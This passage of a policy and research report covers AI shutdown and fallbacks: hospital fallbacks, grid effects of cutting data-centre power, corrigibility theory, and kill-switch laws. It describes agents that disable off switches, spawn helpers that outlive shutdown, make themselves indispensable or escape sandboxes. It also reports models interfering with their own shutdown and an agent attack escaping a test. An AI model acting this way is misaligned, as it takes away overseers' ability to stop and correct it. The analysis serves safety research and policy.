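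How quickly people would recover depends on the cause, though. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people used to such support become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. Attention might return quickly in a real outage, when everyone knows the AI is gone, but a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Until trials can distinguish the two, a hospital should assume that its staff will be less capable without the AI than they were before it arrived, and measure their unaided performance again every year or so.

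### Cutting the power to a large AI site

Shutting down an AI system can also affect services that never used it. An authority with no other way to stop a system might cut the electricity to its data centre. The AI might keep running, because large data centres have batteries and generators, but the grid would suddenly lose one of its biggest customers, which could disrupt the power supply to others.

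Something similar happened by accident in July 2024, when about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, dropped off the grid in Virginia. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the continent's grids, a transmission line fault caused repeated voltage dips, and the data centres' own protective equipment switched them to backup power. The grid operators hadn't expected to lose so much demand at once.

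Power stations can't reduce their output instantly, so the surplus energy makes their generators spin faster and the grid's frequency rises. The initial rate of increase is:

P · f / 2E

When a grid suddenly loses load, its frequency initially rises at a rate of Pf/2E, where P is the lost load, f is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. A grid with 100,000 megawatts of generators running might store 400,000 megajoules. Losing 1,500 megawatts of load would raise a 60-hertz frequency by 1,500 × 60/800,000 = 0.11 hertz per second, which the power stations' automatic controls can usually correct. On a grid a tenth of the size, the same loss would raise the frequency by 1.1 hertz per second, and some generators might disconnect to protect themselves before the controls could respond. That could black out the hospital as well as the data centre.

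The danger comes from how quickly demand drops. If the site's operator reduced the computing load over half an hour, demand would fall by 50 megawatts a minute and the grid could adjust. This requires an operator who still controls the site. An authority that might have to cut the power without the operator's help should agree on a procedure with the grid company beforehand. It should also check what else runs there, because a fallback model in the same building would lose power too.

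### When the service stays down after the AI stops

Perez describes a case in which even a perfect shutdown of an AI agent comes too late. The agent, which allocates a country's electricity, diverts power to its own computing, and the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water shut down. After the agent is halted, the plants' capacity returns only over several days, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. The agent is hypothetical, but in early September 2026 a bloom of cyanobacteria did shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

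Stored water and rationing can make up for a slow restart. A country might get 80 per cent of its water from desalination and 20 per cent from wells, and hold two days' normal use in reservoirs. If desalination stops and people keep using water as usual, the reservoirs must supply the missing 80 per cent and run dry after 2/0.8 = 2.5 days. If the country halves its use, the reservoirs need to supply only 30 per cent of normal use and last 2/0.3 = 6.7 days. If the plants take four days to return, rationing from the start keeps the reservoirs from running dry.

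Perez would therefore require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service when an AI system is interrupted, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. Each sector would have its own rules, because an interruption does more harm in some sectors than in others. Perez would also require the supervising authority to have its own continuity plan, so that it never depends on a system it may have to order stopped.

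Maintaining a defined minimum costs much less than duplicating all of the AI's work, and an operator can use it to decide which functions to drop first. As with the drug orders, the minimum rises the longer the interruption lasts, so the rules would have to set one level for the first day and higher ones for later weeks.

People can't provide even the minimum without information. Perez proposes that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and regularly test whether they can restore them. Individuals would be entitled to a "vault" that no agent can reach, containing usable copies of their own medical and financial records. Copies like these would have helped staff at Mass General Brigham on the first morning, when they had paper but no access to patients' records.

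### People or an older model?

Perez proposes fallbacks that work without AI. Under another proposal, called safe fallback, regulators would require AI companies to prepare a rapid switch from each important model to a weaker, older and more trustworthy one, much as hospitals must have backup power.

Suppose a company receives credible evidence that copies of its newest model are planning a cyberattack together. It would notify the customers who use the model to defend their computers and send their requests to an older model, with instructions rewritten to suit it. It would also make its own alarms more sensitive, while the customers put human security experts on call. The company would bring the newest model back after finding and fixing the fault. It would have planned and tested all of this in advance.

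The case for requiring companies to have a fallback is economic. A company that keeps a dangerous model running earns the revenue, while the public bears much of the harm if something goes wrong, so the company will tend to spend too little on being able to shut it down. A good fallback would also justify shutting a model down on weaker evidence of danger. But this approach works only for models on the company's own servers.

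An older model can handle far more work than people can. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could still use Opus 4.8. But an older model may fail the fourth question in the test, because it may share the newer model's faults or depend on the same servers. A pharmacist working by telephone avoids both problems but is slow.

The hospital can use the older model and keep the pharmacists ready in case it fails. Suppose the older model can carry 90 per cent of the load but has a 20 per cent chance of sharing the fault that stopped the newer one, while the pharmacists can always carry 30 per cent. The older model alone would carry 72 per cent on average, and adding the pharmacists would raise the average to 78 per cent. That is a small improvement, but the main benefit is that when the older model fails too, one time in five, the hospital can still fill 30 per cent of its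 drug orders instead of none. That could save lives if 30 per cent is enough to cover the urgent orders.

### When everyone switches at once

Customers can also arrange to use another company's model. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio, who advises organisations to avoid unnecessary dependence on a single provider. This is good advice for each organisation, but switching providers may fail if they all do it on the same day.

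Suppose three providers handle 50, 30 and 20 per cent of all requests, and each of the two smaller ones can take on 25 per cent more than its normal load. If the largest has to stop and its customers turn to the other two, they have room for only 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 per cent of all requests, a quarter of what the largest was handling. The other three-quarters of its requests would go unanswered, even if every customer had successfully tested the switch on an ordinary day.

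Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that when essential institutions share models or infrastructure, their failures may no longer be isolated. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how likely this is. But the CrowdStrike outage showed that one supplier's mistake can affect hundreds of hospitals in a day, and a government order against one model could do the same.

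A regulator could decide in advance who gets the spare capacity, putting hospitals and water companies ahead of people who want help planning a holiday. Individual customers can't arrange this themselves, which is another reason for the supervising authority to have its own plan.

### Does a fallback that nobody uses still work?

Backups cost money even when they are idle. A hospital has to pay for pharmacists it doesn't normally need, and an AI company has to keep processors available for an older model. A common objection is that this money is wasted, because a backup that nobody uses will have stopped working by the time anyone needs it.

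The objection is right about untested fallbacks. A password expires, a software update changes a format, or the one pharmacist who knew the procedure leaves. Such faults stay hidden, like silent sensor failures. If they occur at a rate λ, and staff test the fallback and repair it at intervals of T, the average chance that it is broken when needed is:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λT

If nobody ever tests the fallback, the chance that it has a hidden fault after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the average number of hidden faults that arise per year. The table below assumes one hidden fault every two years on average, so λ = 0.5. It also assumes that an emergency happens once every five years and does 1,000 units of harm without a working fallback, or 100 with one. A fallback that always worked would therefore prevent 900/5 = 180 units of harm a year.

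| Tests | Chance that the fallback is broken | Harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| None for five years | 92% | 15 |
| Yearly | 21% | 142 |
| Quarterly | 6% | 169 |
| Monthly | 2% | 176 |

A fallback that costs 50 units a year isn't worth having if it has gone five years without a test, but it is well worth having if it is tested once a year. Testing monthly instead of yearly adds eleven tests a year and prevents only 34 more units of harm, about 3 per extra test. Each of these tests is a shutdown that isn't otherwise needed, with the usual risks of stopping and restarting, so monthly testing could do more harm than good. Testing the fallback on one ward on a quiet morning would find most hidden faults with much less risk, though it wouldn't show whether the pharmacists could cope with the whole hospital.

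Regular use of the fallback is an alternative to drills. The pharmacists could handle a tenth of the drug orders without the AI every day, which would expose an expired password within hours and keep the procedure familiar. In an emergency they would have to increase this work several times over, but they would already be used to doing it. A tenth of the orders would take longer every day, so this suits services where the fallback is nearly as good as the AI. The Polish results are a reason to keep checking performance even with regular use.

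Few organisations seem to have got as far as choosing between these options. ITPro reports a July 2026 survey by Kiteworks, a data-security software company, in which 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks benefits from alarming results, and the survey was about stopping agents, so it is only indirect evidence about fallbacks. Still, an organisation that has never tried to stop an agent abruptly is unlikely to have rehearsed an abrupt handover to a fallback.

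The first step is usually an inventory of the AI in use. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that organisations should find out which critical processes use AI models, which providers they rely on, and what data and systems the models connect to. He expects smaller companies to suffer most from a shutdown because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

Even a tested fallback helps only if somebody decides to use it. Pilots are trained and required to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study which found that they do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. A hospital drill should therefore begin with an ambiguous alarm instead of an announcement that the agent is off, and the pharmacist on duty should be able to switch to the telephone without first finding a manager.

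## Would a capable AI let itself be switched off?

A pharmacist who decides to stop the hospital's agent doesn't need its cooperation to revoke its passwords or cut its connections, but a capable enough agent might already have found a way around those controls. Researchers have therefore tried to design agents that have no reason to resist being shut down. Perez thinks they have made real progress but don't yet have a robust solution.

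### Why almost any goal is a reason to keep running

An AI agent can have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't pursue its goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an agent's only goal is to fill as many drug orders as possible. It would fill 100 if it kept running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the staff will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, it will fill 90 orders on average. If disabling the switch takes as long as filling two orders, it can expect to fill 98. An agent that picks the larger number disables the switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to most other goals, so researchers describe self-preservation as an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning one that helps achieve many different ends.

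Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, and staying on can advance one while setting back another. If the agent also counted defying the staff as equal to losing 20 orders, disabling the switch would be worth only 78 orders, so it would leave the switch alone. This is a good reply to the claim that resistance is inevitable. But developers would have to instil that second goal, with enough weight, in the same agent they might need to stop. In experiments that Thorstad reviews, some language models interfered with their own shutdown, although clearer instructions largely prevented it.

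### Making an agent indifferent to the button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave a name to the property that designers want. A corrigible agent doesn't resist when the people in charge correct it or shut it down. Such an agent must do at least four things:

1. tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. refrain from trying to manipulate or deceive them
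3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other agents

Researchers still work from this list, which Nayebi (2026) restates as five requirements.

Utility indifference is one way to remove an AI's motive for resisting shutdown. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether it was destroyed, so that it would gain nothing by taking control.

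Soares and colleagues analysed a version with a shutdown button. Let N be the agent's score for its normal task and S its score for shutting down properly. The agent receives:

- if nobody presses the button: N
- if somebody presses it: S + E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]

E means the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The last two terms compensate the agent for the task it loses. If it expects 100 points from its task and 10 from shutting down, the compensation is 90, so it expects 100 either way. More generally, if p is the probability that somebody presses the button, the agent's expected score is:

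(1 − p) · E[N | not pressed] + p · (E[S | pressed] + E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]) = E[N | not pressed]

Since p cancels out, the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

The agent then plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it can raise its expected task score from 100 to 105 by handing some work to a helper program that ignores the button. The compensation makes up for however badly the shutdown goes, so the agent's expected score is 105 whether or not somebody presses the button. It therefore creates the helper, which keeps running after the agent stops. For the same reason, it won't maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown.

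Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a repair called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent maximises:

E[N | do(not pressed)] + E[S | do(pressed)]

Here "do" means that the calculation fixes the state of the button, whatever the agent has done to influence it. The agent still gains nothing by influencing the button, but now it has to prepare both for the button being pressed and for it not being pressed. Suppose a helper that survives the shutdown lowers S to −1,000. Creating the helper would change the total from 110 (100 + 10) to −895 (105 − 1,000), so the agent doesn't create it.

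The repaired agent still has no reason to keep people informed. If it knows its drug orders are wrong, it gains nothing by telling the staff, and if it stays silent they may never press the button. Soares and colleagues called the problem "wide-open" in 2015. In 2023, Carey and Everitt found that no earlier method made an agent accept correction in every plausible toy problem.

### The off-switch game

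*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that has a positive reason to keep its off switch working. The robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and can take it without asking, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot doesn't. If the robot defers, the human allows the good action and stops the harmful one.

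| What the robot does | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is harmful (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers, and being off is worth 0 | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defers, and being off costs 5 | +10 | −5 | 4 |
| Defers, and a partial shutdown costs 0.5 | +10 | −0.5 | 5.8 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, for a robot, deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than the other options. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its planned action could be either good or harmful, because it loses nothing by asking and the human will stop the action if it is harmful.

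The last two rows are this report's extension of the game. In the fourth, shutting the robot down also stops a vital service. In the fifth, a partial shutdown prevents all the harm and keeps most of the service. If the partial shutdown let through more than 4.5 units of harm, the human would do better to choose the full one. If being off were worth −25, even a well-informed human with a working off switch would let the harmful action go ahead, because −20 is better than −25. Deferring would then be worth −2, the same as acting without asking.

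The proof also assumes that the human makes no mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or harmful. In the original game, deferring is worth 6 − 14e, so the robot should defer as long as e is below 43 per cent. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, it should defer only if e is below 2 per cent.

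Overruling a person makes sense with a toddler, but it is dangerous if the robot is sure and wrong, because that is when people need the switch. The obvious remedy is to keep the robot uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people sometimes choose wrongly, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

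An AI may not always give a human the chance to switch it off, even if that human reasons perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an agent has code for deleting a user's files. The agent knows which version of the operating system the code works on, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. The user therefore can't take the agent's information into account when deciding whether to let it proceed, and in some games of this kind the agent does best by sometimes going ahead without asking.

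### A shutdown that people can afford

Carey and Everitt rule out the switch that nobody can afford to use. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** when the human requests a shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests a shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, carrying on is expected to be worse than stopping.
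- **Caution:** the expected value of shutting down is at least zero, where zero is a level that people find acceptable.

Such an agent is provably beneficial on average. When carrying on looks worse than stopping, the human asks for a shutdown and the agent obeys. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore never worse on average than a shutdown, and the caution condition ensures that a shutdown is acceptable.

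Without the caution condition, an agent could obey every command, hide nothing and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The hospital's agent might replace the old ventilation controls with its own, perhaps just to save money, until no fallback was left. In the table above, the full shutdown (−5) fails the caution condition, and the partial shutdown (−0.5) narrowly fails it. If the hospital could accept a loss of up to 1, the partial shutdown would pass but the full one would still fail.

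Vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for people, which programmers cannot write down exactly. If they could, they would have much less need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt accept this and suggest approximations, such as training agents to prefer actions with small or reversible effects, or having AI advisers debate a plan so that a person can judge it. A hospital can itself do much to meet the caution condition by keeping its fallback fan and its pharmacists ready. Vigilance is harder to achieve, since the proof holds only if the human never misses a necessary shutdown.

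### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody intended it to. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016). Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 points for getting through the main corridor and 8 for using the back corridor. On half its trips through the main corridor, nurses stop it halfway and make it turn back, which scores 0. A learning method that averages the scores from all these trips, interrupted ones included, gives the main corridor a value of 5. The robot therefore learns to take the back corridor, where no nurses stop it.

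Q-learning, a common method, instead values each position by the best action available there. Halfway along the main corridor, the best action is still to carry on, so the corridor keeps its value of 10 however often the nurses intervene. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa, another standard method, safely interruptible too. The result holds in the long run, provided the interruptions leave the agent enough chances to explore.

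However, an agent that doesn't learn to avoid interruptions may still do nothing to help people interrupt it. Carey and Everitt describe Orseau and Armstrong's method as a variant of utility indifference, and the robot has no more reason than before to repair a broken stop button. Developers also usually train language models with other methods, so the result doesn't apply directly to those models. The method is useful because it removes one source of resistance with little extra effort, and developers can combine it with other safeguards.

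### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley set out to explain why it is so hard to make an agent both useful and neutral about its shutdown button. In his scenario, as Thorstad describes it, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Suppose continuing is worth 10, being off is worth 0, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 on average, while reducing the chance of a press to 10 per cent is worth 9, so the agent would prefer to reduce it if it could. If being off were worth more than continuing, the agent would itself try to press the button.

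Thornley's first theorem extends this to any agent that satisfies six assumptions. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarizes his second result, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

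Most of the assumptions are familiar rules of rational choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most questionable assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions and not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might want to keep running only until somebody asks it to stop. The request would also be evidence that continuing could be disastrous.

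This works only if the agent cares what people want, and people are most likely to need the shutdown button when training has failed to make the agent care. Thorstad replies, plausibly, that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still heed an urgent warning of catastrophe, but few hospitals would want to rely on that.

Thornley's own solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. It prefers one course of events to another only if both last the same length of time. For example, it prefers filling 60 orders by noon to filling 50 by noon, but has no preference between 50 by noon and 100 by six o'clock. If it instead valued those two equally, it would prefer 101 orders by six to 50 by noon, and would have a reason to keep itself running. Because it lacks a preference, an extra order doesn't create one, so the agent has no reason to accept even a small loss to change when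 it stops.

Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins on a small grid where pressing a button made the game longer. The training rewarded the agents for choosing randomly between a short game and a long one, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. The agents did nearly as well as possible at both choosing randomly and collecting coins.

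Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, an agent that picks each half the time collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent that always picks the long game collects 100. But a hospital would lose much less, because it could decide how long the agent runs. The random choice matters only when the agent can influence when it stops, which is when the hospital would want it to be neutral.

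### A command that nothing can outweigh

Benavoli and colleagues instead give the shutdown command absolute priority. A finite bonus for obeying the command can be outweighed by the rewards of disobeying. If the bonus is 100 points and each task is worth 10, the agent scores higher by disobeying whenever that lets it complete more than ten extra tasks. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because infinity plus 3 is no different from infinity plus 5, so it couldn't choose the better of two tasks.

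The solution is to score each option with a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the agent obeys the shutdown command and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the value of its tasks. The agent compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. So (1, 3) beats (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 5) beats (1, 3). The same rule stops the agent from shutting itself down when the human wants it to stay on.

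Benavoli and colleagues suggest building this priority into the agent and letting it learn only the value of its tasks from human choices. The agent might learn the wrong rule if it had to learn the priority too. For example, if the training data didn't record whether the human had asked for a shutdown, the agent would learn whichever choice was more common.

Absolute priorities can have absurd results when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an absolute rule against killing could stop a robot from driving at all, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. An agent that puts obeying its stop button above everything else might spend all night testing the button's wire instead of processing drug orders, because even a one-in-a-billion improvement in its chance of obeying would outweigh any number of orders.

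They reply that "shut down when told" is much clearer than most moral rules. They add that people can prepare for the consequences, just as they keep a qualified pilot ready for when an autopilot switches off. That deals with the harm a shutdown might cause, but not with the endless testing. Designers could tell the agent to ignore tiny differences in its chance of obeying, but then obeying would no longer have absolute priority. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such an agent in practice.

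### An agent that aims to shut itself down

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second. The agent runs in a sandbox, or restricted computing environment, inside a second sandbox. The shutdown button is outside the inner sandbox but within the outer one. Developers deliberately make the inner sandbox weak, so that any ability dangerous enough to worry them also lets the agent reach the button. For example, they could tell the agent that visiting a certain website will shut it down. If it gained unrestricted web access, it would visit that website. Until then, the best it can do is work on the tasks people give it.

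An agent like this could waste time trying to escape, though Conitzer expects that a well-designed one would soon give up and get on with its work. Its goal must also be to shut down "gracefully and quickly". Otherwise, it might cause great damage on the way to the button or spend months preparing.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, but it needs four strong assumptions:

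- Every dangerous level of ability lies above a lower level that is already enough to reach the button.
- Developers increase abilities gradually enough to test a system between those two levels.
- That system presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer doesn't claim that these assumptions will hold and proposes the method as an addition to other safeguards. The last assumption is doubtful, since a company that has just lost a valuable product could strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

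The most serious problem for essential services is that people may come to depend on an agent before it switches itself off. It might run a hospital's ventilation for years, then find a way to press the button. Conitzer suggests returning to a slightly less capable model if the damage isn't too immediate. But if the agent escaped by using a widely publicized discovery, the older model might be able to use it too. Conitzer therefore recommends escape routes that an agent either finds at once or never finds.

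### Which of these designs allow a partial shutdown?

Most of this theory is about a single button that turns everything off. After a partial shutdown, the agent keeps running but may do its remaining work less well without the abilities it has lost.

This creates a gap in Thornley's solution. Closing the agent's email account doesn't change how long the agent runs, so the agent can still prefer to keep the account. If it expects to fill 100 orders by six o'clock with email and 90 without, it has a reason to stop the staff from closing the account. Designers could extend the rule so that the agent has no preference between courses of events with different permissions. But the coin experiments varied only the length of the game, so they don't show whether this would work. Conitzer's agent has a similar problem, because losing its email doesn't achieve its main goal of shutting down and may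 make its other work harder.

The indifference methods are easier to adapt. In the formulas above, S could be the score for giving up email while still running the ventilation. When people interrupt one of Orseau and Armstrong's agents, the behaviour they impose could include keeping the fans on. The off-switch game needs only one more option for the human, as in the last row of the table. But each combination of permissions would need its own score, and ten permissions that staff can switch on or off separately have 1,024 combinations.

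Benavoli and colleagues' pair of numbers could give absolute priority to "stop using email" instead of "shut down". However, a full shutdown is a good candidate for absolute priority because the instruction is clear. "Stop using email" is less clear, since an agent could obey it exactly and still leak a record through a drug order.

Carey and Everitt's conditions fit partial shutdown best, because they allow for the harm that stopping can cause. A partial shutdown may meet the caution condition when a full one does not. The obedience condition would have to specify which functions stop, and the vigilance condition would have to still apply afterwards. Carey and Everitt note that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction, but an agent that has lost access to email and still runs the ventilation could resist, so somebody has to keep watching it.

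## What do laws and bills require of a shutdown?

Nobody can yet build an agent that is certain to accept a shutdown, so lawmakers have focused on the companies and people who run AI systems. A law can require them to keep a working off switch, specify who may order them to use it, and fine them if they refuse. When people depend on the system, it also matters whether the law allows a partial shutdown, accounts for the harm that stopping can do, and sets out how the system returns to service.

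Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping an AI system. None of the forty fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume.

### Europe, Korea and China

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as AI that triages emergency patients or acts as a safety component in the water supply. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation, or use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a safe state.

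If the hospital's agent counts as high-risk, a button that simply stopped the fans in the isolation rooms wouldn't satisfy Article 14, because a room without ventilation isn't in a safe state. The article also allows a partial shutdown, such as closing the agent's mailbox, since that is one way of intervening in its operation.

Article 26 is less flexible. If the hospital has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use of the system. Read literally, this means the hospital must suspend the whole agent, including ventilation and drug orders, because of leaked emails. A court might accept that closing the mailbox is enough, but the wording leaves this unclear. The article also doesn't specify when the hospital may resume using the agent.

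This duty would be manageable if the hospital had a fallback, but the Act doesn't guarantee one. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must withstand faults, and the technical solutions "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A supplier that achieves resilience some other way can leave out such plans. The hospital could then be legally required to suspend its agent with nothing to replace it.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

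Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. A 2026 Chinese rule explicitly allows a partial shutdown by directing providers to limit functions or stop. Perez found no complete account of how operation resumes in either country.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which came close to becoming law in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative under their control. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded, which was realistic because a developer can't switch those off.

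The bill did not include a comparable requirement to be able to disable a single ability. But it did require a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, as appropriate, whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The criticism is fair from the hospital's point of view, because a cheap model that controls the ventilation can do more harm than an expensive one that drafts letters.

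### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It uses the same $100 million threshold, measured by the market price of the computing power. It applies only to companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Unlike SB 1047, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

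Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop running the model
- cut off its users
- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that poses a risk
- shut the system down

Suspending a use pattern is a partial shutdown. It might mean blocking every request to write code that exploits a software flaw while the rest of the service continues.

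When it writes these rules, the department must also consider graduated measures, including slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It must consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. These considerations cover much of what a safe partial shutdown needs, but the department could consider them and still require nothing beyond the four abilities in the list.

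The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The order may include any of the four listed actions, but disabling a capability and moving users to a backup aren't among them. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes officials ordering a company to disable a particular capability before resorting to a full shutdown. The bill probably permits such an order, because its list of actions isn't exhaustive. But if the rules never required the company to prepare for one, the company may be unable to comply, and officials would be left with less targeted measures.

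An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. This ties the order to the danger but doesn't require anyone to weigh the harm of stopping the model. Suppose a model unexpectedly causes $100 million of losses at a bank while a thousand hospitals are using it to order drugs. A full shutdown might be proportionate to the incident and still do more harm than it prevents. The department must consider critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but not when it issues an order. SB 1047 handled this better because its duty applied at the moment of shutdown. Congress could fix the problem by adding a sentence to the section on emergency orders.

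Under the bill, the department could use this power only after an incident has occurred. That is narrower than the description given by one of the bill's supporters, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who says it lets the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the incident need not have hurt anyone. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, as well as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer and operator didn't intend. The last three are early warnings, so the department wouldn't necessarily have to wait for a disaster.

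### Would it have applied in June and July?

The press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the government's use of an export law against Anthropic's models. The bill as introduced probably would not have covered either event.

The bill may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, because a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out that the test involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The testing exclusion is useful because testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and companies would have a reason to test less if every success could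 lead to a shutdown order.

Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion stops applying once agents escape, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the open internet isn't one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the test was still running. A rule explicitly ending the exclusion when a system affects anyone outside the test would remove the doubt and still protect ordinary testing.

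The bill may not yet cover Claude Fable 5, which earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic released it in June 2026. The wording suggests that the $500 million must come from that particular model. On that reading, no new model would be covered before the January after its release, however dangerous it was. The department could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems. But the bill doesn't require it to update the definition of a covered incident, which may not include cases where a user talks a model past its safeguards. The model is then pursuing the user's goal, and it's arguable whether that counts as a goal its operator didn't intend.

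### Getting back into service

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. Preserving the weights makes a restart possible, but the bill has no clause on when or how to restart the model.

The company can appeal, but the order stays in force during the appeal. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department then has five days to decide, and if it doesn't, the request is automatically denied. The company could therefore wait a week and get no explanation. It can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

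The bill's procedure would have let Anthropic appeal in June, but it would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. Perez notes that existing stop provisions contain almost nothing about the kind of staged, evidence-dependent reopening that followed.

A law could make a shutdown order lapse after, say, 14 days unless the department renews it and gives reasons. This would limit the length of a needless shutdown, but it could also return a dangerous system to full service because an official missed a deadline. The lapse could instead restore access only for hospitals and other essential services while everyone else waits for a decision.

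The laws and bills with the most detail compare as follows:

| | Partial shutdown | Harm of stopping | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Allowed | Counted through the "safe state" | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Unclear | Not mentioned | Not covered |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No duty to prepare for disabling one ability | Developer must consider critical infrastructure | Not covered |
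| AI Kill Switch Act, rules | Required for users and use patterns, considered for capabilities | Department must consider critical infrastructure | Not covered |
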